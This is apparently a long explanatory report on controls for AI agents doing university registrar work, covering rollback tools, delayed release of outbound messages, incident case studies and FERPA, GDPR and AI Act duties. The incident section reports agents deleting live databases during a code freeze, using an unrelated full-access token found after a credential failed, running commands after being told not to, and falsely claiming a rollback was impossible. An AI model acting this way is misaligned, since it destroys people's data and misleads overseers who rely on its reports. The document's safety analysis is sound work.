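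STRATUS, an agent system for cloud operations, divides its repairs into short stages and saves the state at each one. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them. STRATUS uses a score for the severity of the fault to decide whether to keep or reverse a stage. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, compares this safeguard to a rollback mechanism. A registrar has no equivalent score, because the record of a student withdrawn by mistake looks the same as the record of any other student who has left.

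Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, checks whether an action has an inverse before the agent takes it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Exact reversals score highest, compensating actions lose points for what they leave behind, and irreversible effects score 0. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

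score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

If a status change scores 1, a fee change 0.9 and an outside message 0, the withdrawal as a whole scores 0, so POLAR would block it, as it does anything below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on customer-service tasks in three industries, and POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. With POLAR, four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but five did worse on retail tasks. These scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented, but they suggest that blocking every hard-to-reverse action gets in the way of ordinary work. A registrar's agent has to send letters, so hard-to-reverse actions should go to a clerk for approval instead of being blocked.

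### Why a disclosure is permanent

If the agent sends a transcript to the wrong address, the university can ask the recipient to delete it. But the university can't check whether the recipient kept a copy or forwarded it, and can't make the recipient forget the grades. Correcting the transcript doesn't help, because the harm came from the disclosure, not from an error in the document.

The university can reduce the risk of disclosing a transcript to the wrong person by changing the tool so that the agent sends a link instead of an attachment. The link leads to the transcript on the university's server and starts working only after a day. If somebody notices the wrong address before the recipient opens the transcript, the office can disable the link. The server's log also shows whether anyone has opened the transcript. Once someone has, the disclosure is as permanent as with an attachment.

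Chen and colleagues' Cordon applies this kind of delay to everything an agent sends. While the agent works, Cordon makes file changes only in a temporary copy and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. When the task is ready, software checks it as a whole, including which information went into each message. If the task passes, Cordon saves the changes and releases the messages. If not, it discards both. Cordon can't take back a released message and keeps only the details needed for a correction.

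The team tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a rule violation, such as sending a summary of a confidential file to an outside service. An agent without protection committed all 45 violations. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. When a person approved the actions Cordon had held, a task took 31 seconds on average instead of 26, an increase of about 23%. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

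The researchers designed the test tasks around the risks Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it catches other errors. Cordon would probably release the wrong withdrawal, because it involves no secret data, outsider or forbidden action. An outbox helps with this kind of mistake mainly by giving people time to notice it.

### How long to wait

Suppose that 20 of the year's 1,500 withdrawals are wrong, and that someone notices 12 of them within a day, another 5 within a week and the last 3 later. The office could hold back all outside effects for a fixed time:

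| Waiting time | Errors caught before release | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| One day | 12 | 1,480 correct withdrawals take a day longer |
| One week | 17 | 1,480 correct withdrawals take a week longer |

Waiting one day catches 12 errors. Waiting another six days catches only 5 more, while students who really are leaving can't get the confirmation they may need for a landlord or a new university.

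The table is based on the assumption that people notice errors just as quickly when nothing has been sent out. That is doubtful, because the student is the person most likely to spot the mistake and may hear nothing during the wait. The office should therefore write to the student at once, but with a question instead of a confirmation: "You have asked to leave the university on 3 March, not just one course. Is this correct?" This message does little harm if the agent has misread the request. The office should send it to the address in the student's record, since an address taken from the incoming email might belong to someone else.

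Each effect can have its own waiting time. The letter and the fee change could wait a day. The international office could hold its report until shortly before the legal deadline, and the aid office could wait until the day before a payment is due. If the aid office waited longer, the university would pay aid to students who had left and then have to ask for the money back.

The office also has to decide what happens if nobody replies before the time runs out. Automatic release is reasonable if the student ticked "leave the university" on a form. If the agent inferred from an email that the student wanted to leave, a clerk should read the email first.

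### What the agent still carries after a repair

An agent may still have the wrong information after the database is repaired. Its session may still contain the line "Student 20417 withdrew on 3 March", and it may have saved a note saying the same. If the student asks for proof of enrolment the following week, the agent could refuse because of the old note without checking the record. Shah and Kathrotia call this incomplete restoration. They say that a rollback must also remove or mark the abandoned steps in the session history, and undo anything the agent saved to memory during those steps.

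Deleting the note may not be enough either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that a deleted memory can survive in summaries the agent wrote before the deletion. The finance agent may also have its own note about the withdrawal.

Traces can even remain on the computer that runs the model. To save time, a model server may store calculations from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of openly available models, in which researchers abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the model's input. In 25 of 63 cases, the stored calculations still changed a decision they should not have affected. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. The fault can occur only if the server keeps a session open after the abandoned step, and Shah and Kathrotia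 expect it mainly in long conversations. A university that rents its model usually can't inspect the server, but it can close the session and start a new one.

Few agent systems offer rollback. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that restore a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues expect the last kind to be the rarest. Their collection centres on agent memory and isn't complete, so it may leave out recovery tools from other fields. Still, a registrar shouldn't assume that a product has an undo function, and should ask the supplier which of these kinds of rollback it offers.

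An agent that starts every case in a new session, with no saved notes, avoids most of these problems, but it has no memory of the correction. If the student's original email is still marked as open, the agent may read it again, misunderstand it in the same way and withdraw the student a second time. The clerk who reinstates the student therefore has to close the original request and open a new one to drop the statistics course.

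## What have real incidents shown about these controls?

In the best-known incidents, an AI agent with access to a live database deleted it, and how much was lost depended on whether a copy survived. An attempt to stop the agent would usually have come too late. These incidents happened in software projects, not universities. The theft of student records from the supplier PowerSchool involved no AI agent, but it shows how much data a single credential can expose in education.

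### Replit: a wrong answer about the undo

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, which lets customers create software by describing it. The agent deleted a database of business executives' contact details, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. It did this during a code freeze, an order to change nothing.

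The agent was working on the development version of the app, used for building and testing, but it could also delete data from the live (production) database. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", and that the company began to separate development and production databases automatically. Evidently, no technical block enforced the code freeze.

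When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway, and "the rollback did work", according to the posts that LatestLY reproduces. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a reversible deletion could have become a permanent loss. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know what recovery options it had. A registrar in the same position should ask the database administrator whether the data can be restored.

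Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, and Fast Company credits Replit. Lemkin wrote in a post that Replit's built-in function worked, so both are probably right.

The press coverage relies heavily on the agent's explanations. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement that it "panicked instead of thinking" and its rating of the damage as 95 out of 100. Neither shows which commands ran, or when. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had happened.

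Restoring the data may also have put evidence at risk. According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverts the conversation with the AI as well as the database. An office should therefore copy the action log elsewhere before restoring anything.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a borrowed token

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't work, the agent looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts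 PocketOS's data, in a single call that took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway confirmed this in its reply, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts differ on other points:

| Question | Crane, a day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
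| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token has full rights | Yes, down to one project or environment |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the deleted volume | They looked unavailable, and Railway keeps other copies off-site |
| Did the data come back? | Only from a three-month-old backup | Yes, all of it |

It is no longer disputed that Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware, and Leib (2026) writes in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies confirm it. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, so it is unclear whether the backups PocketOS had relied on would have been enough.

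Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, though it admits that its process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to get. But most of the narrower tokens it lists restrict where the agent can act, such as in one project, but not what it can do there. A token for the live project might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database. Similarly, a registrar who limits an agent to the student information system hasn't yet decided whether it may delete records there.

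Both sides published the same command, so nobody disputes what ran. Railway's system treated the command like any other authenticated request, such as one from a customer's scheduled program. When Crane asked the agent why it ran the command, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but like other explanations that models give afterwards, it may itself be only a guess.

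Nobody could have stopped the agent in nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was fast for a person but far too late to prevent the damage. Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules both prohibited destructive actions. In an earlier Cursor case that Crane describes, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. These points rely on Crane's account, but they are consistent with the laboratory finding that written rules make agents overstep less often but don't prevent it entirely.

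When customers deleted a volume on Railway's website, they could recover the data for 48 hours. The agent used the programming interface instead, where deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions through the interface and to the deletion of backups. A student information system could have a similar gap, with a confirmation box for clerks but none for programs, so the registrar should test every safeguard through the route the agent will use.

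Recovering all the data did not prevent harm in the meantime. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A university that lost its enrolment records on the Friday before an exam would face similar disruption over the weekend, even if all the data were restored on Monday.

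### Later cases in 2026

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 erased a small website's live database. The only source is a developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, an article on a Russian security news site. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems without asking.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, to compare two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma needs a spare "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from outdated files. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated files didn't include them.

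The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. Someone asked to approve it might well have agreed, and a rule against commands containing "delete" would have let it through. The danger came from one argument, the database address. A gateway that compared this address with a list of test databases would have blocked the call. So would a login with no right to empty tables, although the agent needed some rights to change the database because the developer wanted it to make repairs. A separate test database would have let it do that work safely.

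Within minutes, the agent reported that it had destroyed the database. This was true, but the Replit agent's statement about the rollback was false. In both cases, the owner could tell whether the agent was right only by checking the database. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

A case from September is even less certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, fast enough to delete one file for each of 30,000 students in just over a minute.

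### PowerSchool: one support login, many schools

PowerSchool supplies student information systems to schools. On 28 December 2024 it received a ransom demand from someone who had copied student and staff records, and it told the schools on 7 January 2025. The Alberta privacy commissioner's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (OIPC, 2025) cites news reports that at least 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers were affected worldwide. The Ontario privacy commissioner's *Privacy Complaint Report* (IPC, 2025) puts the number in Ontario at about 3.86 million people.

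The thief used a technical support worker's login. PowerSchool first described this person as a former contractor, then as a subcontractor who was still working there at the time of the theft. The Ontario commissioner relied on the later version but could not confirm it. The login opened a support portal that did not require a second proof of identity from PowerSchool's own users. From there, the thief could enter the student system of any customer whose remote support setting was on. A script then copied the student table and the educator table from each system.

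The regulators' reports differ on why so many schools had that setting on. PowerSchool told Alberta OIPC that the setting switched off by default 30 days after installation, and that only customers could turn it back on. The Ontario report relays a similar account, in which many school boards chose "always on". Alberta's commissioner found PowerSchool's explanation highly unlikely, given the scale of the theft and evidence from school boards, some of which hadn't known that this means of access existed. Either way, access was open when nobody needed support. PowerSchool says that customers without the "always on" setting escaped the theft. This is the company's own claim, but it is consistent with how the portal worked and suggests that granting access only on request would have protected many more schools.

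Unlike PocketOS, PowerSchool had time to stop the damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Interim Fact Sheet for PowerSchool Group LLC* (2025), the thief first entered a student system on 19 December and was last active early on 28 December, about eight and a half days later. PowerSchool disabled the account the thief had used about 30 hours after that. Monitoring software was running throughout, but it may have had little to detect because the thief used an ordinary web interface and no malware. CrowdStrike both supplied that software and investigated the theft, so it is not a neutral judge of why the theft went undetected.

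The investigators also found that someone had used the same login to enter the support portal between 16 August and 17 September 2024. They couldn't tell whether it was the same person. They also couldn't tell whether whoever logged in had opened any student records, because the student system's logs did not go back far enough. PowerSchool (2025) believes that the copying took place only in late December, but the logs that could confirm or disprove this are missing. The logs would have had to go back 134 days from the ransom demand to cover the first known login.

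Schools with their own logs could check what PowerSchool told them. New York State's education department (NYSED, 2025) advised every school body to do so, because some had found that their logs contradicted the notice they had received. One school division in Alberta learned that its student system was still online, although PowerSchool had confirmed shutting it down in 2022. A university that halts an agent or closes an account should also test that the access has ended.

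The schools still had all their data after the theft, so there was nothing to restore, and nothing could undo the disclosure. PowerSchool paid a ransom and was shown a video of the data being deleted, but in May 2025 someone used the same data to demand money from school boards. A court sentenced a 19-year-old student to four years in prison for the crime. Official inquiries continued into the following year, and Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) announced another report in May 2026.

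### Why quiet errors are missing from the record

PowerSchool discovered the data theft because the thief demanded money, and users notice within minutes when a database disappears. There is no such warning when an agent opens a disability file it doesn't need, and a student withdrawn by mistake is almost as easy to miss.

This difference can badly distort the public record. Suppose that in one year, agents across many organisations cause 10 sudden deletions, 1,000 wrong edits and 10,000 unneeded reads. If 5 of the deletions, 2 of the wrong edits and none of the reads become public, deletions will make up 71% of the public cases but less than 0.1% of all the events. These numbers are invented, but the laboratory tests, in which some agents over-read in up to half of cases, suggest that quiet faults are far more common than the public record shows.

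Publicity also depends on who is affected. Each of the four agent incidents became known because one person posted about it on social media. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib. A registrar who finds 20 wrong withdrawals will probably write to the 20 students and have no reason to tell anyone else.

None of the four incidents involved education, staff or health records. The University of Missouri System's story of a browser agent that began grading comes closer, but it is second-hand and includes no information about lasting harm. The lack of such incidents here does not show that agents handle these records safely, because universities have only recently begun to use agents for this work and most of the errors agents would make in it would be easy to miss.

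Larger collections of incidents have the same gap. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That is many more than the well-known cases in the press, but no such list can include errors that nobody noticed. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

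Early incident reports can also stay online uncorrected after later news contradicts them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, lists "significant data loss". It is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that the data was back. The AI Incident Database, a separate public list, mentions the recovery. Someone relying on the OECD entry alone could wrongly count the incident as a permanent loss.

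### Which control would have changed each outcome

Narrower access would probably have prevented or reduced the damage in at least four of the five incidents. A halt could realistically have helped only at PowerSchool, and only if somebody had noticed the theft.

| Incident | Control that would have changed the outcome | Could a halt have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Access: no route from the development version to the live database | The code freeze was a stop order, and it failed |
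| PocketOS, April 2026 | Access: a token for the test environment only. Undo: a 48-hour delay on every deletion | No, the deletion took nine seconds |
| Small website, July 2026 | Access: a separate test database, or a check on the database address | Hardly, because the agent raised the alarm only afterwards |
| Project files, September 2026 (alleged) | Undo: a copy that the agent could not reach | Only within 103 seconds |
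| PowerSchool, December 2024 (no AI agent) | Access: remote support only on request. Log: entries going back at least 134 days, to show what happened in August | Yes, for eight and a half days |

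## What do privacy and AI laws require about access, logs and correction?

American and European law both require universities to limit who sees personal records and to correct wrong ones. Neither has a general rule requiring universities to log every record an AI agent reads, but logs can be useful. After the PowerSchool theft, schools with their own logs could check the supplier's account of it.

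Statutes, regulations and court judgments bind a university. Guidance shows how a regulator is likely to apply them, and a law firm's commentary is only an informed opinion. Lawmakers wrote most of the access rules on the assumption that people would read the records, so applying the rules to an AI agent usually takes some interpretation.

### FERPA: who counts as a school official?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) is the US federal law on education records. It covers institutions that receive federal education funding, including through their students' grants and loans. The regulations, reproduced in the US Department of Education's *FERPA*, define an education record as recorded information that relates directly to a student and that the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains. This excludes ordinary staff files, so FERPA doesn't restrict an agent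 that works on them.

A university normally needs a student's signed consent before it discloses their records. Routine office work relies on an exception for "school officials" with a "legitimate educational interest" in the record. The university sets the criteria for both terms and must publish them in a yearly notice to students.

A university must also use "reasonable methods" to ensure that officials can open only the records in which they have such an interest. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so a university may rely on a written policy instead of technical barriers, as long as the policy works. That may be defensible for clerks, but it would be hard to defend for an agent, because written rules usually reduced over-reading in the tests but didn't end it. Giving the agent a token that opens only one student's enrolment entry would be much better evidence of a reasonable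 method than giving it a clerk's login to 30,000 files.

FERPA defines a party as an individual, agency, institution or organization. Software is none of these, so on the regulation's wording an AI agent probably can't be a school official itself. If the university runs the agent and its model on its own computers, the natural reading is that the registrar is the official and the agent is a tool. If an outside company runs either of them, the records reach that company, and it needs to qualify as an official. The Department opened the exception to outside suppliers in a 2008 rule, the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), which also introduced the duty to limit officials' access. A supplier has to meet three conditions:

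1. It does work for which the university would otherwise use employees.
2. The university has direct control over how it uses and maintains the records.
3. It uses the records only for the agreed purpose and doesn't pass them on without permission.

A company that runs the withdrawal agent easily meets the condition about employees, since clerks used to do the job. Direct control is harder to show, and the regulation doesn't define it. A contract that specifies what the company may keep and sets a deadline for deleting it would help. A company that trained its general models on the records would probably be using them for its own purposes.

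A browser agent that a clerk installs without telling anyone is much less likely to qualify, because the university has no agreement with the browser's supplier and no control over what the supplier keeps. When the agent reads a student's file on the clerk's screen, the university may be disclosing the file to the supplier without consent.

The Department can withhold federal money from a university that doesn't correct a violation. If the Department finds that a supplier improperly passed records on, the university must deny that supplier access to student records for at least five years. If that supplier provides the student information system, the university would have to replace the system.

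### The gap in FERPA's disclosure record

FERPA requires a university to record each request for access to a student's records and each disclosure from them. Each entry must name the party and its legitimate interest, and the university must keep the entries for as long as it keeps the student's records. But the regulation exempts school officials, so these entries don't provide a useful log of what agents read.

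| What the agent does | Does FERPA require an entry? |
|---|---|
| Reads a file as the registrar's tool | No |
| Passes a file to a supplier that qualifies as a school official | No |
| Sends a student their own record | No |
| Sends a transcript to a lender with the student's written consent | No |
| Sends a transcript to a university the student is applying to | Yes, unless the student consented in writing |
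| Sends a transcript to a stranger by mistake | Yes |

So the withdrawal agent could open all 30,000 files in one night, and this rule wouldn't require a single entry. The university might well have broken its duty to limit access, but the disclosure record wouldn't show it. The exemption probably made sense when officials were teachers and clerks opening a few files a day. With an agent, the exemption leaves out of the record the kind of excessive access that is hardest to notice by other means.

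The rule is less clear when a supplier forwards records to another company, for instance when a start-up's agent runs on a rented model. FERPA lets a university allow this on certain conditions, one of which is that the university's disclosure record names the further companies and their interests in the records. The exemption for school officials mentions only the general duty to keep the record, not this condition. A cautious university would therefore list the model company, although one could argue that there is no record to add it to.

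FERPA also requires reasonable methods to identify and authenticate anyone who receives a student's information. An agent that includes enrolment details in replies to any email address would have trouble meeting that standard. A form that students submit after logging in would meet it more easily.

### Correcting a record under FERPA

Students may inspect their education records, and the university has at most 45 days to comply with a request. It must not destroy any of those records while the request is outstanding, so automatic deletion has to be able to skip them.

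Students arguably also have a right to see the agent's action log. An entry about student 20417 fits the definition of an education record because it relates to a student and the university keeps it. The university could reply that the log is a security record about its software, even though it contains student numbers. If the definition covers the log, students could inspect it to find out what the disclosure record leaves out.

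A student who thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading can ask the university to amend it. If the university refuses, the student can ask for a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. The decision must be based only on evidence presented at the hearing, so a log that links the agent's change to the student's original message could decide the case. A student who loses can add a statement to the record, and the university must include it whenever it discloses the disputed part.

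These rights are too slow to prevent most of the harm from a wrong withdrawal. The university must decide "within a reasonable time", but in the earlier example the aid office cancelled a payment the day after the error. The registrar can correct an obvious mistake at once, without a formal request, but FERPA does not then require the university to tell the outside bodies that received the wrong status. After a successful hearing, the university must amend the record and tell the student in writing, but it still has no duty to tell a lender.

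### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since 25 May 2018 and covers staff as well as students. It places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A university is normally the controller, and the company that supplies its agent is usually a processor. The duties in the table are binding law, while the right-hand column applies them to the withdrawal agent.

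| Duty | Articles | For the withdrawal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the data that the purpose needs (minimisation) | 5(1)(c) | It doesn't open medical letters |
| Keep data secure, in proportion to the risk | 5(1)(f), 32 | It has narrow access, and staff can recover lost records |
| Be able to demonstrate compliance (accountability) | 5(2), 24 | The university can show what the agent read and changed |
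| Let processors act only on the controller's instructions | 29 | The supplier doesn't use the records for its own ends |
| Give people access to their data and facts about its use | 15 | Students can ask what the university did with their records, and why |
| Correct inaccurate data | 16 | The registrar reverses a wrong withdrawal |
| Tell recipients about corrections | 19 | Outside bodies learn that the student never left |

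The GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting data, "whether or not by automated means". If the agent opens a disability file during a withdrawal, the university has processed health data, even if the agent never mentions the file and no person sees it. The silent accesses in Lee and colleagues' tests would all count as processing.

The GDPR does not explicitly require a university to log each read. That duty is a strong inference from the regulation's accountability and security requirements, because a university without such a log would struggle to demonstrate that its agent read only what it needed. The inference doesn't settle how detailed the log must be.

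### Pankki S: a right to know who looked, when and why

*Pankki S* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives people a way to use such a log. The claimant, J.M., was an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. He learned in 2014 that staff had looked at his customer data several times during the last two months of 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked, on which dates and for what purpose.

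The bank explained the purpose but withheld the employees' names. One of the customers J.M. advised was owed money by somebody with J.M.'s surname, and the bank had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. The Finnish data protection authority sided with the bank, reasoning that the log contained the employees' personal data, not J.M.'s.

The Court held that J.M. was entitled to the dates and purposes of the look-ups. The dates let a person check whether each look-up was lawful at the time. A log also shows how often and how intensively staff consulted the data, which helps the person judge whether the stated purpose is true. The bank might therefore have to supply a copy of the information in the log.

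J.M. had no general right to the employees' names. The GDPR entitles people to know the recipients of their data, but employees who act on their employer's authority and instructions are not recipients. A person can obtain those employees' names only if this is essential for exercising that person's GDPR rights, and the employees' own rights must also be taken into account. Someone who still doubts the employer's explanation can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the log itself.

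Denmark's regulator has a rule of thumb for this balance, according to *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*, a commentary by the law firm CLEMENS. An organisation should name the employee if the person asking gives a specific reason for wanting the name, but it may have grounds to withhold the name if the person only wants general access to the log. This is national guidance, and regulators in other countries may decide differently.

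The Court also found that the right of access does not depend on the controller's type of business, so the same right applies to a university registrar's log. It gave no weight to the fact that J.M. was an employee, so a lecturer can ask about look-ups in a personnel file just as a student can ask about look-ups in an enrolment record.

### If the reader was an agent

The judgment concerned human readers, so applying it to AI agents is a matter of interpretation. The right to know the dates and purposes of processing should readily extend to agents, since it doesn't depend on who or what did the processing. If the withdrawal agent opened a student's file on 3 March, the student can ask when and why it did so.

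The purpose of each look-up is harder to supply. The bank's internal auditors had a statement from every employee who had opened J.M.'s data. An agent's later explanation can't replace such a statement, so the university needs to record the purpose when the agent reads the data, for instance by storing the withdrawal's case number with each log entry. If the agent worked through a clerk's login, the university may be able to list when the look-ups happened but not which task each one served.

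If the agent opened a disability file that it didn't need for the withdrawal, the university has no good purpose to report. To answer truthfully, it would have to say that the agent opened the file unnecessarily, which comes close to admitting a breach of data minimisation. But that answer could also let a student discover over-reading, a fault that leaves no wrong entry in the records.

The Court protected employees' names because they are personal data, and a program has no data protection rights. A university therefore has little reason to hide that an agent read a record. It is less clear whether the university must disclose this without being asked, because the judgment grants a right to the dates and purposes of access, not to the reader's identity. A clerk who approved the agent's action would have the same protection as the bank's staff.

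Unlike a clerk, an agent's supplier that receives student files to run a model on them seems to be a recipient under the GDPR, which defines a recipient as a person or body to which the controller discloses data, "whether a third party or not". The Court had already ruled in another 2023 case that people can ask for the specific recipients of their data. On this reading, a student could learn which model company received their records, while FERPA might not require the university to record the company's name.

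### Freezing and correcting a disputed record

Under Article 18, anyone who contests the accuracy of their data can require the controller to restrict its use while checking it. In the earlier example, a student who had complained on the Tuesday could have insisted that the university stop relying on "withdrawn" until it had read the original request. The aid payment, the room and the immigration report would then have been unaffected. For this to work, the registrar must be able to mark a status as disputed, and the finance, aid and housing systems must not act on a status marked that way. The "withdrawal pending" status could also serve this purpose.

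After a correction, Article 19 requires the university to report the change to each recipient of the wrong data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The immigration authority and an outside lender are recipients. Under the Court's reasoning about employees, the university's own housing office probably isn't a recipient, but the university is still responsible for the accuracy of the data in all its systems. For both duties, the registrar needs the list of systems that copy enrolment statuses.

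People can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. A student whose aid arrived late because of a mistaken withdrawal might have a claim, but would have to show that the university breached the GDPR, and an error alone may not be enough.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

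Ending someone's enrolment is clearly significant. But if a student ticks "leave the university" on a form and the agent records it, the student made the decision and the agent only carried it out. It looks much more as though the agent made the decision if it concludes from an ambiguous email that the student wants to leave, or if it withdraws students who haven't logged in to the course platform for three weeks.

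A decision that a clerk approves still counts as solely automated under Article 22 unless the clerk has a real influence on it. European regulators say in their guidance that token involvement is not enough and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. If a university's clerks approved decisions as rapidly as Anthropic's testers did, the university would have a weak argument that a person had decided.

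British universities follow the UK's version of the GDPR, which imposes much the same duties on access, security and correction as the EU's. *Pankki S* doesn't bind British courts, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit, though they may take it into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British limits on solely automated decisions. Britain has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act.

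### When the AI Act starts to apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the most explicit rules on logging and stopping AI systems, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. They don't yet apply to high-risk uses in education. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week earlier.

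| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including education and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

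Advice from before July 2026 may still give the old date. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would give suppliers an agreed way to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, covering suppliers' quality management.

A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Whether a public university counts as a public authority may depend on national law. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's model is a significant design change, but a university should treat it as one.

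The amending law mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. That listing creates no special duties for universities that use agents.

### Is a registrar's agent high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists four uses of AI in education. It also covers AI that recruits staff, evaluates their performance, or affects decisions on promotion and dismissal.

| Use listed in Annex III | Example of an agent |
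|---|---|
| Deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions | Ranks applicants for a degree |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer learning | Grades essays |
| Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | Places new students in a foundation year |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Flags suspected cheating in an online exam |

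An agent that carries out withdrawals at the student's request does none of these, so it probably falls outside the list. Changes of address, transcript orders and fee entries also seem to fall outside it. An agent that decides by itself whether an absent student has lost their place is more likely to be covered, because it affects access to education.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. An agent that copies finished grades from a spreadsheet into the student information system might qualify, if Annex III covers it at all. The supplier has to document its reasons beforehand and register the system. According to the Act's text in EdLaw's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, the exemption is never available for profiling,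 which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If a European university used an agent like Arizona's to pick out students whose grades are falling, it would have to consider both the entry on learning outcomes and the rule that profiling is never exempt.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The guidelines include examples of high-risk, exempt and other systems. They also cover complex and agentic systems, according to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the draft, involving a person doesn't change a system's classification. An agent that ranks applicants would therefore still be high-risk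 even if a clerk approved its rankings. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and they "do not alter the legal framework", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, while Stanford University's risk tiers depend more on what a system can do. An agent with a clerical purpose and a powerful credential can therefore harm thousands of students without falling under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

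### Logs, oversight and stopping under the AI Act

If an agent is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The 2026 amendments did not change the four articles most relevant here.

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
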